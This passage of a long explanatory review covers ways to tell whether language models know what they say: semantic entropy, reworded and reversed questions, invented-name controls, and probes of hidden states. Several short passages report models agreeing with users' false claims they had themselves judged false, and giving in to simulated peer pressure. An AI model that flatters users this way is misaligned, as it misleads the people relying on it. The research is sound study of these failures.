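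Some of that loss is avoidable. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to choose among the answers of three small models, using 800 questions with known answers for each test. The program used how similar the answers were, how sound the reasoning looked and how confident each model was. It was 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote. Kohli had less success reweighting the votes of the nine judges. The more stable methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall from independent voting, even when the weights came from questions with known answers. Kallem's program could also use the text of the answers.

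### When agreement is good evidence

The cases where agreement was good evidence and those where it wasn't are easier to compare as likelihood ratios for Bayes' rule. The last column below gives the probability of high agreement when the most common answer was right, divided by its probability when that answer was wrong.

| Who agreed, and on what | Right overall | Right with high agreement | Odds multiplied by |
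|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, MATH-500 (Liu) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 9 |
| Four models, GPQA (Liu) | 36.9% | 76.9% | 6 |
| Nine judges, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 72.0% | 90.9% | 4 |
| Four models, MMLU-Pro (Liu) | 45.8% | 70.2% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with itself, GPQA (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) | 63% | 80% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 with itself, GPQA (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

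The ratios for mathematics and science are close, and correcting the two grading mistakes that Liu found would bring the GPQA ratio up to about 9 as well. Unanimity was therefore about equally strong evidence in both subjects. The unanimous mathematics answers were more reliable mainly because the models were already much better at mathematics. These ratios are rough, since the MATH-500 ratio depends on about two errors and the GPQA ratio on six, but none is close to the 64 that three independent models would give in the opening example.

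High agreement also doesn't mean that accuracy has improved. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested polling on five benchmarks where answers are hard to verify, and found no consistent gain in accuracy even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. This doesn't contradict Liu's results. Polling helps when a model can reach the right answer but sometimes makes errors, because those errors differ from one attempt to the next. If the most common answer comes from a misconception, more polling only identifies that misconception more reliably.

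When models answer from a pattern, their agreement can be worth nothing as evidence. Suppose that 60% of towns with a Station Road once had a railway station, and that every model answers "yes" when asked whether such a town had one. The models would say yes whether or not the town had a station, so the ratio is 1. For someone who already knows that the town has a Station Road, the probability stays at 60%, however many models agree and however separately their developers trained them. This is worse than the copying example, where the first model's answer at least depended on whether the claim was true.

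## Questions that test whether a model knows what it says

If every model says that any town with a Station Road once had a railway station, asking more models about one such town is useless, but asking one model different questions can reveal more. Several tests that need only a chat window vary the question to check whether the answer depends on the particular town or only on its having a Station Road.

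### Asking the same question again

A model with no information about a date may give a different one each time it is asked. Counting the different answers is hard because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings.

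They ask a question about ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version of the formula that needs only p_k, the share of answers in group k:

semantic entropy = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Suppose a model answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. Counted as three different answers, these have an entropy of 1.09. But they all mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is zero. Now suppose the model is asked when a village station opened, and answers 1874 five times, 1881 three times and 1869 twice. The semantic entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 1.03. Ten different years would give 2.30.

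In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 gave a different function for the protein STARD10 each time, so the entropy was rightly high. In another, it gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. Both answers are right, but the method put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, meaning it was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure for ordinary entropy over wordings was 69%, and chance would be 50%.

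A model that answers from a pattern will vary its answers only if several fit the pattern about equally well. If one answer is far more typical than the rest, the model may give it every time and look as if it knows. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) describes this with questions about the occupations of little-known people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes confidently repeated a common answer, such as "politician".

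### Errors that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors directly. Whenever an open model got a trivia or science question wrong, they drew 15 more answers. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. They then measured how well several methods could tell errors from correct answers, again using AUROC:

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
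|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The semantic entropy result almost follows from the definition, since an answer that never varies has zero entropy and no correct answer can score lower. The other two rows are more informative because Tan and colleagues didn't use those measures to select the errors.

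Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The sampling was only moderately random, and some of the repeated errors might have varied if it had been more random.

There is less evidence about stronger models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that taking several answers per question made no meaningful difference to the scores of eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test. This would be expected if the models repeated their errors, but the leading models already scored at least 92%, so they had little room to improve.

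Taking a model's most common answer can even make it less accurate. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers the rest of the time. A single answer is right 30% of the time, but the most common of a thousand answers is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting backfired on 57% of graduate-level science problems for one model family and 66% for another.

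When one model repeats an error, other models often don't. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This is encouraging for anyone who compares models, although the figure counts a match only if Llama was just as consistent. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that GPT-4.1 and Claude mostly repeated the wrong answers they shared.

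A model can repeat an error even when it has the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers from models that had such knowledge. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of such errors with low semantic entropy, which means that the model's sampled answers mostly had the same meaning.

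Anyone who uses these scores should count abstentions separately. A model that answers "I don't know" ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, the same as one that gives the right answer ten times. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that entropy becomes less useful for this reason as models learn to decline.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can reveal information that the first wording didn't. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, by rewording each question about ten times and varying the instructions and the randomness of the answers.

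Of the questions that a model first got wrong, it answered 62% correctly in at least one version. On another 36%, it was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced that share to 4%, because the models then expressed doubt at least once on most of these questions. Explicitly allowing a model to decline is therefore worth trying before anything more elaborate. On average, seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining errors.

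However, one correct answer among many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. When the researchers used 30 wordings, a model that could sometimes answer a question typically got only 13% to 17% of the wordings right. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

Kim, Gal and colleagues use "confabulation" only for errors that persist however the question is reworded, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use it only for errors that vary. Both kinds of error are confabulations in the broader sense of claims without support. Rewording a question does little to show that a model is relying on a pattern. Every version of the question about the town will mention Station Road, so a model that relies on the name will keep saying yes.

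### Asking about related facts

Someone who knows who held an office usually knows something else about the officeholder. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score. Its dataset contains 2,000 target facts, each with about eight related facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated candidates for the related facts, which then went through screening, verification and expert annotation.

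The researchers asked models the target question 30 times and each related question 10 times, then calculated

neighbour-consistency score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m)

Here p(target) is the share of correct answers to the target question, and p₁ to p_m are the shares for its m related questions. Suppose a model always gets the target right and gets four related questions right 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. The product of the four shares is 0.0144, and its fourth root times 1.0 for the target gives a score of about 0.35. The ordinary average of the four would be 0.5. The score is lower because low values pull down a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, and a single related question that the model never gets right would reduce the score to zero.

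In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues added misleading context to 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after seeing other supposed assistants agree on that name.

This drop shows that a consistent answer can be easy to overturn, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the information, since people also give in to a unanimous group when they know better. The main experiments are more useful because they test whether the score predicts which answers a model will keep. The researchers took facts that each model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35% that scored highest with the 35% that scored lowest. Under pressure from simulated peers, Qwen3-30B's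 accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the high-scoring facts and 28.8 points on the low-scoring ones. For the reasoning version of the model, the drops were 11.3 and 22.6 points.

So the score provides information that repetition alone does not. But Qwen3-30B still answered about 71% of the low-scoring questions correctly under pressure, so a low score does not prove that an answer is fragile, let alone that it is a guess.

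A model that calls an obscure person a politician because that is the typical answer will struggle to name the person's party, constituency and years in office. It can guess each of these, but it will seldom guess all of them correctly. The test fails if the related facts are easy to guess. Someone who knows only that Viana is a Brazilian mathematician could guess that he speaks Portuguese. The best related questions have answers that don't follow from the target fact.

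The score also needs an answer key, because it counts correct answers. Without one, a user can check only whether the answers fit together, and a coherent falsehood will pass. A model that wrongly accepts that a seahorse emoji exists, for example, can infer a matching code point and date. These answers agree because they all come from the same mistake. Asking each question in a separate session stops the model from fitting later answers to earlier ones, but the model will probably make the same inferences each time.

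A model can also learn a falsehood and its details together. A model that learned from the false Zenodo records for "Elena Vasquez", for example, could list titles and publication dates consistently. Its answers would count as correct under an answer key compiled from the same records.

### Asking about something that doesn't exist

A control question shows how much of an answer comes from the pattern. The tester asks the same question about real and invented examples and compares the answers. If a model says that nine out of ten real towns with a Station Road had a station, and says the same about invented towns, the identity of the town makes no difference to its answers.

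*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on 62,411 invented terms and names, made by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". Jung and Gonen dropped any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When asked what an invented term or name meant, six widely used open models explained it 33.4% of the time instead of declining. When asked whether it existed, they neither declined to answer nor denied that it existed 16.2% of the time. Evidently, models are more likely to accept that something exists when the question assumes it does.

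Overall rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. However, a low rate can result from general caution, because models that often declined questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones. The control therefore needs matching questions about real things.

Jung and Gonen count any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination, which is sometimes too strict. One of their invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has made a reasonable inference from the words. It would be confabulating if it added a date of discovery.

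Good controls take care to make. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names of cities, drugs and diseases from the letter pairs common in real ones, then checks databases and the web for accidental matches. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched the training text of the models it tested and found that its invented names typically appeared no more than twice, compared with hundreds of times for the real ones. Names from novels and games are less suitable because models may have read about them. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this distinction.

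Having a language model invent the names has a similar drawback. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) used GPT-5.1 to create traps such as "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology". The professor doesn't exist, but Eleanor Vance is the heroine of Shirley Jackson's novel *The Haunting of Hill House*, so the name isn't new to models.

A tester can also ask about an invented detail of something real. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, talked to 12 models about 1,000 highly rated films and then asked the question in the title. On average, the models confirmed such a scene in 40.9% of the films, but only an estimated 11.6% contain a reference to Hitler, so the confirmations were false for at least 29% of the films.

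The lowest rate, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, isn't evidence of detailed knowledge either. Even if all those confirmations were right, the model missed more than half of the films that do mention Hitler.

A wrong answer to such a leading question can come from ignorance or from a tendency to agree with the user. In another experiment, Dutta and colleagues had five models write false statements about films, then presented each model's statements back to it as the user's favourite scenes. DeepSeek accepted 64.6% of them, Gemini 58.7% and GPT-5 13.3%. Yet in a separate check, the models had marked most of these accepted statements as false. A neutral question, such as "Does this film mention Hitler?", is therefore a better test of knowledge.

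Even a well-made control that uses an invented town can be too easy. A model may decline to answer because it has never encountered the name, and answer about a real town because it has seen that name in a list. It could still be guessing from the pattern, with no information about the real town's railway. A stricter control is a real town of similar size that has a Station Road but never had a station. If the model answers no for that town and yes for the original one, its answers depend on more than familiarity and the street name.

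### Turning the question round

A reversed question gives the model the answer and asks for the subject. For example, a model that has named an actor's mother might then be asked to name the mother's famous son. A model that guessed the first answer from a pattern can rarely answer the reversed question. "Politician" is a plausible guess at an obscure person's occupation, but nobody could identify the person from that word alone.

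A wrong answer is much weaker evidence than a right one, because a model may learn a fact in one direction but not the other. *The Reversal Curse* (2024), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time and questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" 33% of the time. A model that fails the second kind of question may still have real information about the first. Even a right answer shows only that the model has linked the two names, and it could have learned that link from a false web page.

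Indirect questions identify invented references better than asking whether a paper is real. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Ayush Agrawal and colleagues asked models several times, in separate sessions, who wrote a paper the model had cited. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented papers and often gave correct ones for real papers.

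One way to score the overlap between two lists is to divide the number of names they share by the number of distinct names across the two. If one session gives Chen, Patel and Ruiz and another gives Chen and Lindqvist, the overlap is one name out of four, or 0.25. An average near 1 over many pairs of sessions suggests the model has learned something specific about the paper.

Default names can defeat the test. If Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in missing authors the way it named fictional experts for Brzozowski and Chung, nearly every session would give "Aris Thorne" as the author of a paper that doesn't exist. The tester can also ask about a made-up title as a control. If the model names the same author for it, the model's consistency is worthless as evidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* found that its entropy signal pointed the wrong way on questions about citations, and concluded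 that such questions need an external lookup.

### Changing a familiar case

If a model's answer depends on the specific case it is asked about, the answer should change when the case does. A tester can alter one detail of a famous case and see whether the model's answer matches the new version or the familiar one.

*Mandela-Bench* uses 1,507 edited pictures to test whether models know what they say. Most of the pictures contradict one known fact each. In one, George Orwell appears at the 1986 World Cup final, 36 years after his death. Even when the prompt told models to check the people, objects and period, only Gemini 3.8 Flash identified what was wrong in more than half of the pictures (55.1%). GPT-5.6 came next with 36.0%.

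In another set, the researchers replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one. When asked who was in the picture, one model still named the public figure 72.7% of the time, and Kimi-K3 62.1%. Some of these answers are understandable, because the clothes, pose and setting still suggest that person.

When shown only the face, Kimi-K3 could distinguish the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. But it judged the whole edited photograph to be authentic in 63.6% of those 55 cases, so it often failed to use a difference it could detect.

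Cropping the picture helped Kimi-K2.6 detect people inserted away from the main figure. On the full pictures, its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of forgeries and originals it judged correctly, was 59.0%. Adding a caption with the true event and date left it at 58.7%, but combining the caption with a crop that removed most of the familiar scene raised it to 76.3%. This suggests that recognising the scene was part of the problem, although a crop may also simply make the inserted person easier to notice.

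The classic example in text is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. As Kim, Gal and colleagues explain, people readily answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. A model may have learned this well-known trick, so a fresh alteration makes a better test. A tester could write a short account of the first Moon landing in which Buzz Aldrin steps out first, then ask who was first according to the account. A model that answers "Neil Armstrong" has reported the familiar version. The words "according to the account" are essential because without them Armstrong is the right answer.

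*MemoReason* (2026) applies the idea systematically by replacing the real names in documents with invented ones. The tester can then count how often a model gives the original name. Asking similar questions about an unfamiliar document is also useful, since a model that makes as many mistakes there is simply reading badly.

This test can't show where the original answer came from. A model that answers Armstrong when the correct answer is Aldrin still knows who was first on the Moon, and a model that answers Aldrin has shown only that it can read the prompt. Failing the test does show that the model sometimes ignores the details of the case it is given, which matters whenever a user's case differs from the usual one.

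### One claim, test by test

Suppose several models give 1964 as the year a small English town's railway station closed. Britain closed many small stations in the 1960s, so the models could have produced this typical answer without any information about that particular town.

The first step is to ask each model ten times, in separate sessions, and to allow "I don't know". The station's existence and the year it closed need separate scores, because a model might say every time that there was a station, which gives an entropy of zero, but name six different years. It would then be guessing the year, and the original match would be partly luck. If every model says 1964 every time, they aren't guessing at random, but they could still be following a strong pattern or repeating a learned error. They would probably also reject the claim that the station did not close in 1964.

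The next questions cover related facts, such as the exact day of closure, the company that built the line and the name of the next station. If the models disagree about all of these, they have at most learned the year. If they agree on the day, the agreement probably comes from a common source, which may or may not be right, rather than from a general pattern. Closures usually took effect on a Monday, and two models picking at random among the Mondays of 1964 would match only about 2% of the time.

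The controls are ten invented towns and ten real towns that never had a station. If the models also give closure dates in the mid-1960s for most of these, their answer about the first town is almost worthless. If they decline to answer or say there was no station for the invented towns, but give dates for the real ones, they are probably responding to familiar names. If they get both groups right, their answer about the first town is probably based on something they learned about it.

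The reversed question leaves out the town and asks which stations on that line closed in 1964. If the models give a short list that includes the town, they have linked it to the line and the year. Leaving it out is only slight evidence that they don't know the fact, because they may have learned it only from the town to the year.

Finally, the tester writes a short passage in which the station closed in 1958 and asks what year the passage gives. A model that answers 1964 can't be trusted to report accurately on a document that contradicts it. An answer of 1958 shows that the model can read the passage, but it is not evidence of when the station really closed.

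If the models pass every test, a pattern is unlikely to explain their answers, but they could also pass by repeating a wrong date from a widely copied list of closed stations. If the training text is public, a search might find that list. Asking about events after the training cutoff would rule out such a source, but that doesn't help with a station that closed decades ago. Someone has to look up the closure notice to find out whether the date is right.

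## What a model's internal states show

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes while it answers. These numbers might differ between a remembered date and a guessed one, even when the two answers look the same. The list of numbers that a layer passes on for one token is called a hidden state. In the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each hidden state contains 8,192 numbers.

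### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. To build one that detects wrong answers, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers, mark each reply right or wrong, and save the hidden state from a chosen layer and token. They then fit one weight for each number in the list, plus a constant, so that wrong answers get high scores and right answers get low ones:

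P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w · h is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and b is the constant. The function σ turns any total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, which is why papers on probes often mention a "truth direction".

Researchers test the probe on questions they didn't use to fit it, and usually score it by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. A probe can score above 0.5 just by using clues such as the question's topic. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tested probes on financial questions, found that controls with random initialisation, presumably untrained networks, reached about 0.63.

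A high score means the hidden state contains useful information, but the model may not use it. To test this, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes.

### Familiar names and the default to decline

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction that often corresponds to something people can recognise.

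Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature inside the model was active almost only on known names of all four types, and another almost only on unknown ones. The feature for unknown names was also active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

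Ferrando and colleagues then added these directions to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. With the unknown-name direction added, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and, in one example, a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had otherwise declined to discuss.

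The additions were about twice as large as the hidden state, so they show that the feature can control refusals, but they don't show how much it normally does. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features also affected how much information later layers copied from the name to the place where the answer begins. The unknown-name feature reduced this copying, even for known names.

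Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of its Transformer Circuits Thread. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. When a user asked the same thing as a question, it declined. The researchers traced which features influenced the first word of the reply:

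1. Features for "can't answer" are active by default whenever the text is a conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.
2. A name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball".

When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

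The same features may explain an ordinary confabulation. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to name one. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson, and suppressing them in the Karpathy question eventually made the model decline. The model had apparently answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, although it couldn't recall a paper of his. This is a single example from a study that reported the cases its methods could explain, so it doesn't show how many confabulations arise this way.

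### Detecting invented names as a model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. They asked models for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported or not. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 84% of them. Each item's score is its highest token score, because an error can lie in a single token, such as the last digits of a year.

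The AUROC scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is for a version that also adds small trainable parts to the model, which can slightly change how it writes.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with added parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
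| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The mathematics result is the most surprising because the solutions contain no invented names. It suggests that the probe detects something broader than the errors it was trained on. In mathematics on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, though, semantic entropy did about as well as the simple probe.

Even the better probe isn't accurate enough to rely on. On long factual answers, it catches 72% of invented items when allowed to flag 10% of the real ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are invented. The probe flags 72 of those and 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings are false. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score got too high. Doing this enough to make the answers meaningfully more reliable also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

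The probe tests for invented items, so it can miss a false connection between real ones, such as Karpathy and the ImageNet paper.

*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) measures how strongly the hidden states of the answer depend on those of the question, without training a probe, and treats weak dependence as a sign of confabulation. The method's AUROC, averaged across six models, was about 29% higher in relative terms than that of the best other method that needs only one answer.

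### Neurons associated with hallucination

A neuron is one of the small units that do the computing within a layer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, trained a probe on trivia questions with a penalty that forced most of its weights to zero. In each of six open models, fewer than one neuron in a thousand remained. They compared these neurons with equally small random sets:

| Questions | Accuracy with selected neurons | Accuracy with random neurons |
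|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training domain) | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| General web questions | 63–72% | 53–60% |
| Biomedicine | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Invented things | 43–97% | 51–81% |

The selected neurons therefore keep some of their predictive value outside the training domain. The last row is harder to interpret. Four models scored above 85%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, worse than with random neurons. The high scores may only reflect how easy it is to tell a refusal from an answer by reading it, since the right response to a question about an invented medicine is presumably to decline.

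When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, the models generally accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave in to a user's objections and complied with harmful requests more often. The neurons may therefore be related to a general tendency to comply rather than specifically to false claims. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, which suggests that they form during pre-training.

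Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the test on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. In Gemma, detection worked well on trivia (AUROC 0.81) and biomedicine (0.97), but poorly on web questions (0.63). They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which makes detection easier.

The particular neurons mattered much less than the original study suggested. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets of questions, 19 closely matched an unselected neuron in activity, and none was selected for all three sets. Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, slightly more than silencing random neurons, which apparently lowered it to 48.2%. This result doesn't support switching these neurons off to make a model more accurate.

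### What a probe detects

In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that existing probes fail to generalise and probably don't measure what a model believes, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Negation is a simple test. If a probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" has only learned to detect words that often occur together, it will also accept "Paris is not in France".

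Other studies found similar limits. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transfer between tests of factual recall but not generally to other tasks. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues partly confirmed earlier results but found that the probes generalised poorly to text written by language models. A feature's name can also be misleading. In another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic reports that asking a model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" feature, even though the model could answer the question.

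The most important version of the objection for confabulation comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025). In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, they argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. For example, a model could use the same association between Obama and Chicago to produce both the true statement "Barack Obama studied in Chicago" and the false statement "Barack Obama was born in Chicago".

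Researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to each of two open models and sorted the wrong answers. They blocked the model from using information from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of its answers changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as driven by an association. For Llama 3, 1,406 errors met this criterion and 7,381 did not.

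Probes distinguished the second group from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but they reached only 0.58 to 0.69 for the association-driven errors. The probability of the answer's tokens did no better than chance at detecting association-driven errors (0.49). Those errors made up about 29% of the errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and only about 1% on those with the fewest, so they are mostly a problem with familiar subjects.

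Training the model to decline had similar limits. After training on examples of the other errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on association-driven errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Part of this contrast comes from how the errors were sorted. An error counted as association-driven if the model relied on the subject's name as much as it does for correct answers. The result still shows that a sizeable group of errors looks much like recall, and that a detector can score well overall while detecting that group poorly.

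A failed transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks a general truth direction, since the probe may have missed it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) revisited the negation test and argued that success depends more on the model than on the probe. However, it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, which suggests it had learned more than the topic. The same probes were close to chance (about 0.55) at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the tests together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that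 models have both general and specialised truth directions.

The combined probe's success is less convincing than it sounds. In one test, the model had to play a dishonest person, and a true statement counted as the lie. A probe that detected only truth would fail that test, so the combined probe must also respond to the context. Changing the hidden state along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may not use that direction when it answers.

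*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe trained on plain statements still separated true from false ones in chat format, with scores of 0.92 and 0.99 for two models. But the paper notes that such a probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A false claim that fits a strong pattern is both coherent and likely, so the probe's success on ordinary statements is weak evidence that it would detect false claims that models make consistently.

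A model's hidden states can contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In a task with about 50 possible answers, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where the model had answered wrongly, and the probe identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time. Such a probe is useful when a model fails to use information it has, but not when the model never had the information.

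### Shared errors seen from the inside

Researchers have found internal features that indicate whether a model recognises a name in Gemma, Llama and Claude, which come from three different companies. They had to search for these features separately in each model, so the models share a similar mechanism rather than identical neurons or directions.

Obeso and colleagues also tested probes across five models. A probe attached to one model read that model's hidden states as it processed another model's text, and typically scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. A probe on one model can therefore usually detect names that another model invented, which is encouraging for anyone who uses a second model as a check. Because each probe read only its own model's hidden states, the result doesn't show that the two models' hidden states are alike. *HalluWord* (2026) describes a more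 direct approach for models that also process images, using a learned conversion that lets one model's probe read another model's hidden states.

Probes of a model's internal states can detect confident errors, but less reliably than errors that vary between attempts. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same set of questions, the probes scored 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied and 0.75 to 0.86 on errors that the model repeated every time. On a different set, the scores for repeated errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. *Confidently Wrong* looked only at questions that a model had answered the same way eight times. Probes scored 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from the model's output. Random controls reached 0.63, so the gain over them was real but modest. The probes' advantage was largest for calculation errors, such as using the right figures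 in the wrong operation, which may have little in common with a missing fact.

Tan and colleagues raised the scores for repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 by also running each answer through a second model and using its hidden states. Much of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on science questions, Qwen's own hidden states gave a score of 0.83, those of Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.87, and the two together gave 0.88.

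This method works only if the second model doesn't make the same error. If both models have the same false association, both sets of hidden states will probably look like recall. Gorbett and colleagues used internal activity to determine which claims their models classified as true, and the models still classified many of the same false claims as true.

How easily a shared confabulation can be detected from models' internal states probably depends on its cause. If several models guess about an unfamiliar town from its Station Road, their internal states may show that the town's name is unfamiliar. A seahorse emoji combines two familiar things, so that sign may be absent. A false closure date that several models learned from the same list would be hardest to detect, because each model would be recalling it.

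No published study seems to have tested probes specifically on errors that several models share. Researchers could compare questions on which several open models repeatedly give the same wrong answer with questions on which only one model repeats an error. If probes did worse on the first group, shared errors would look more like knowledge than other confident errors do.

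## Retrieval: giving the model sources to answer from

If several models learned a wrong closure date from the same list of stations, asking more questions or using a probe probably won't expose the error. Someone has to look the date up. With retrieval, the system does this by fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. When this works, the answer depends on a record of the specific thing the user asked about.

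### From question to cited answer

Suppose a user asks when the railway station in a small English town closed. A typical system answers in five steps, and a guess of 1964 can remain after all five.

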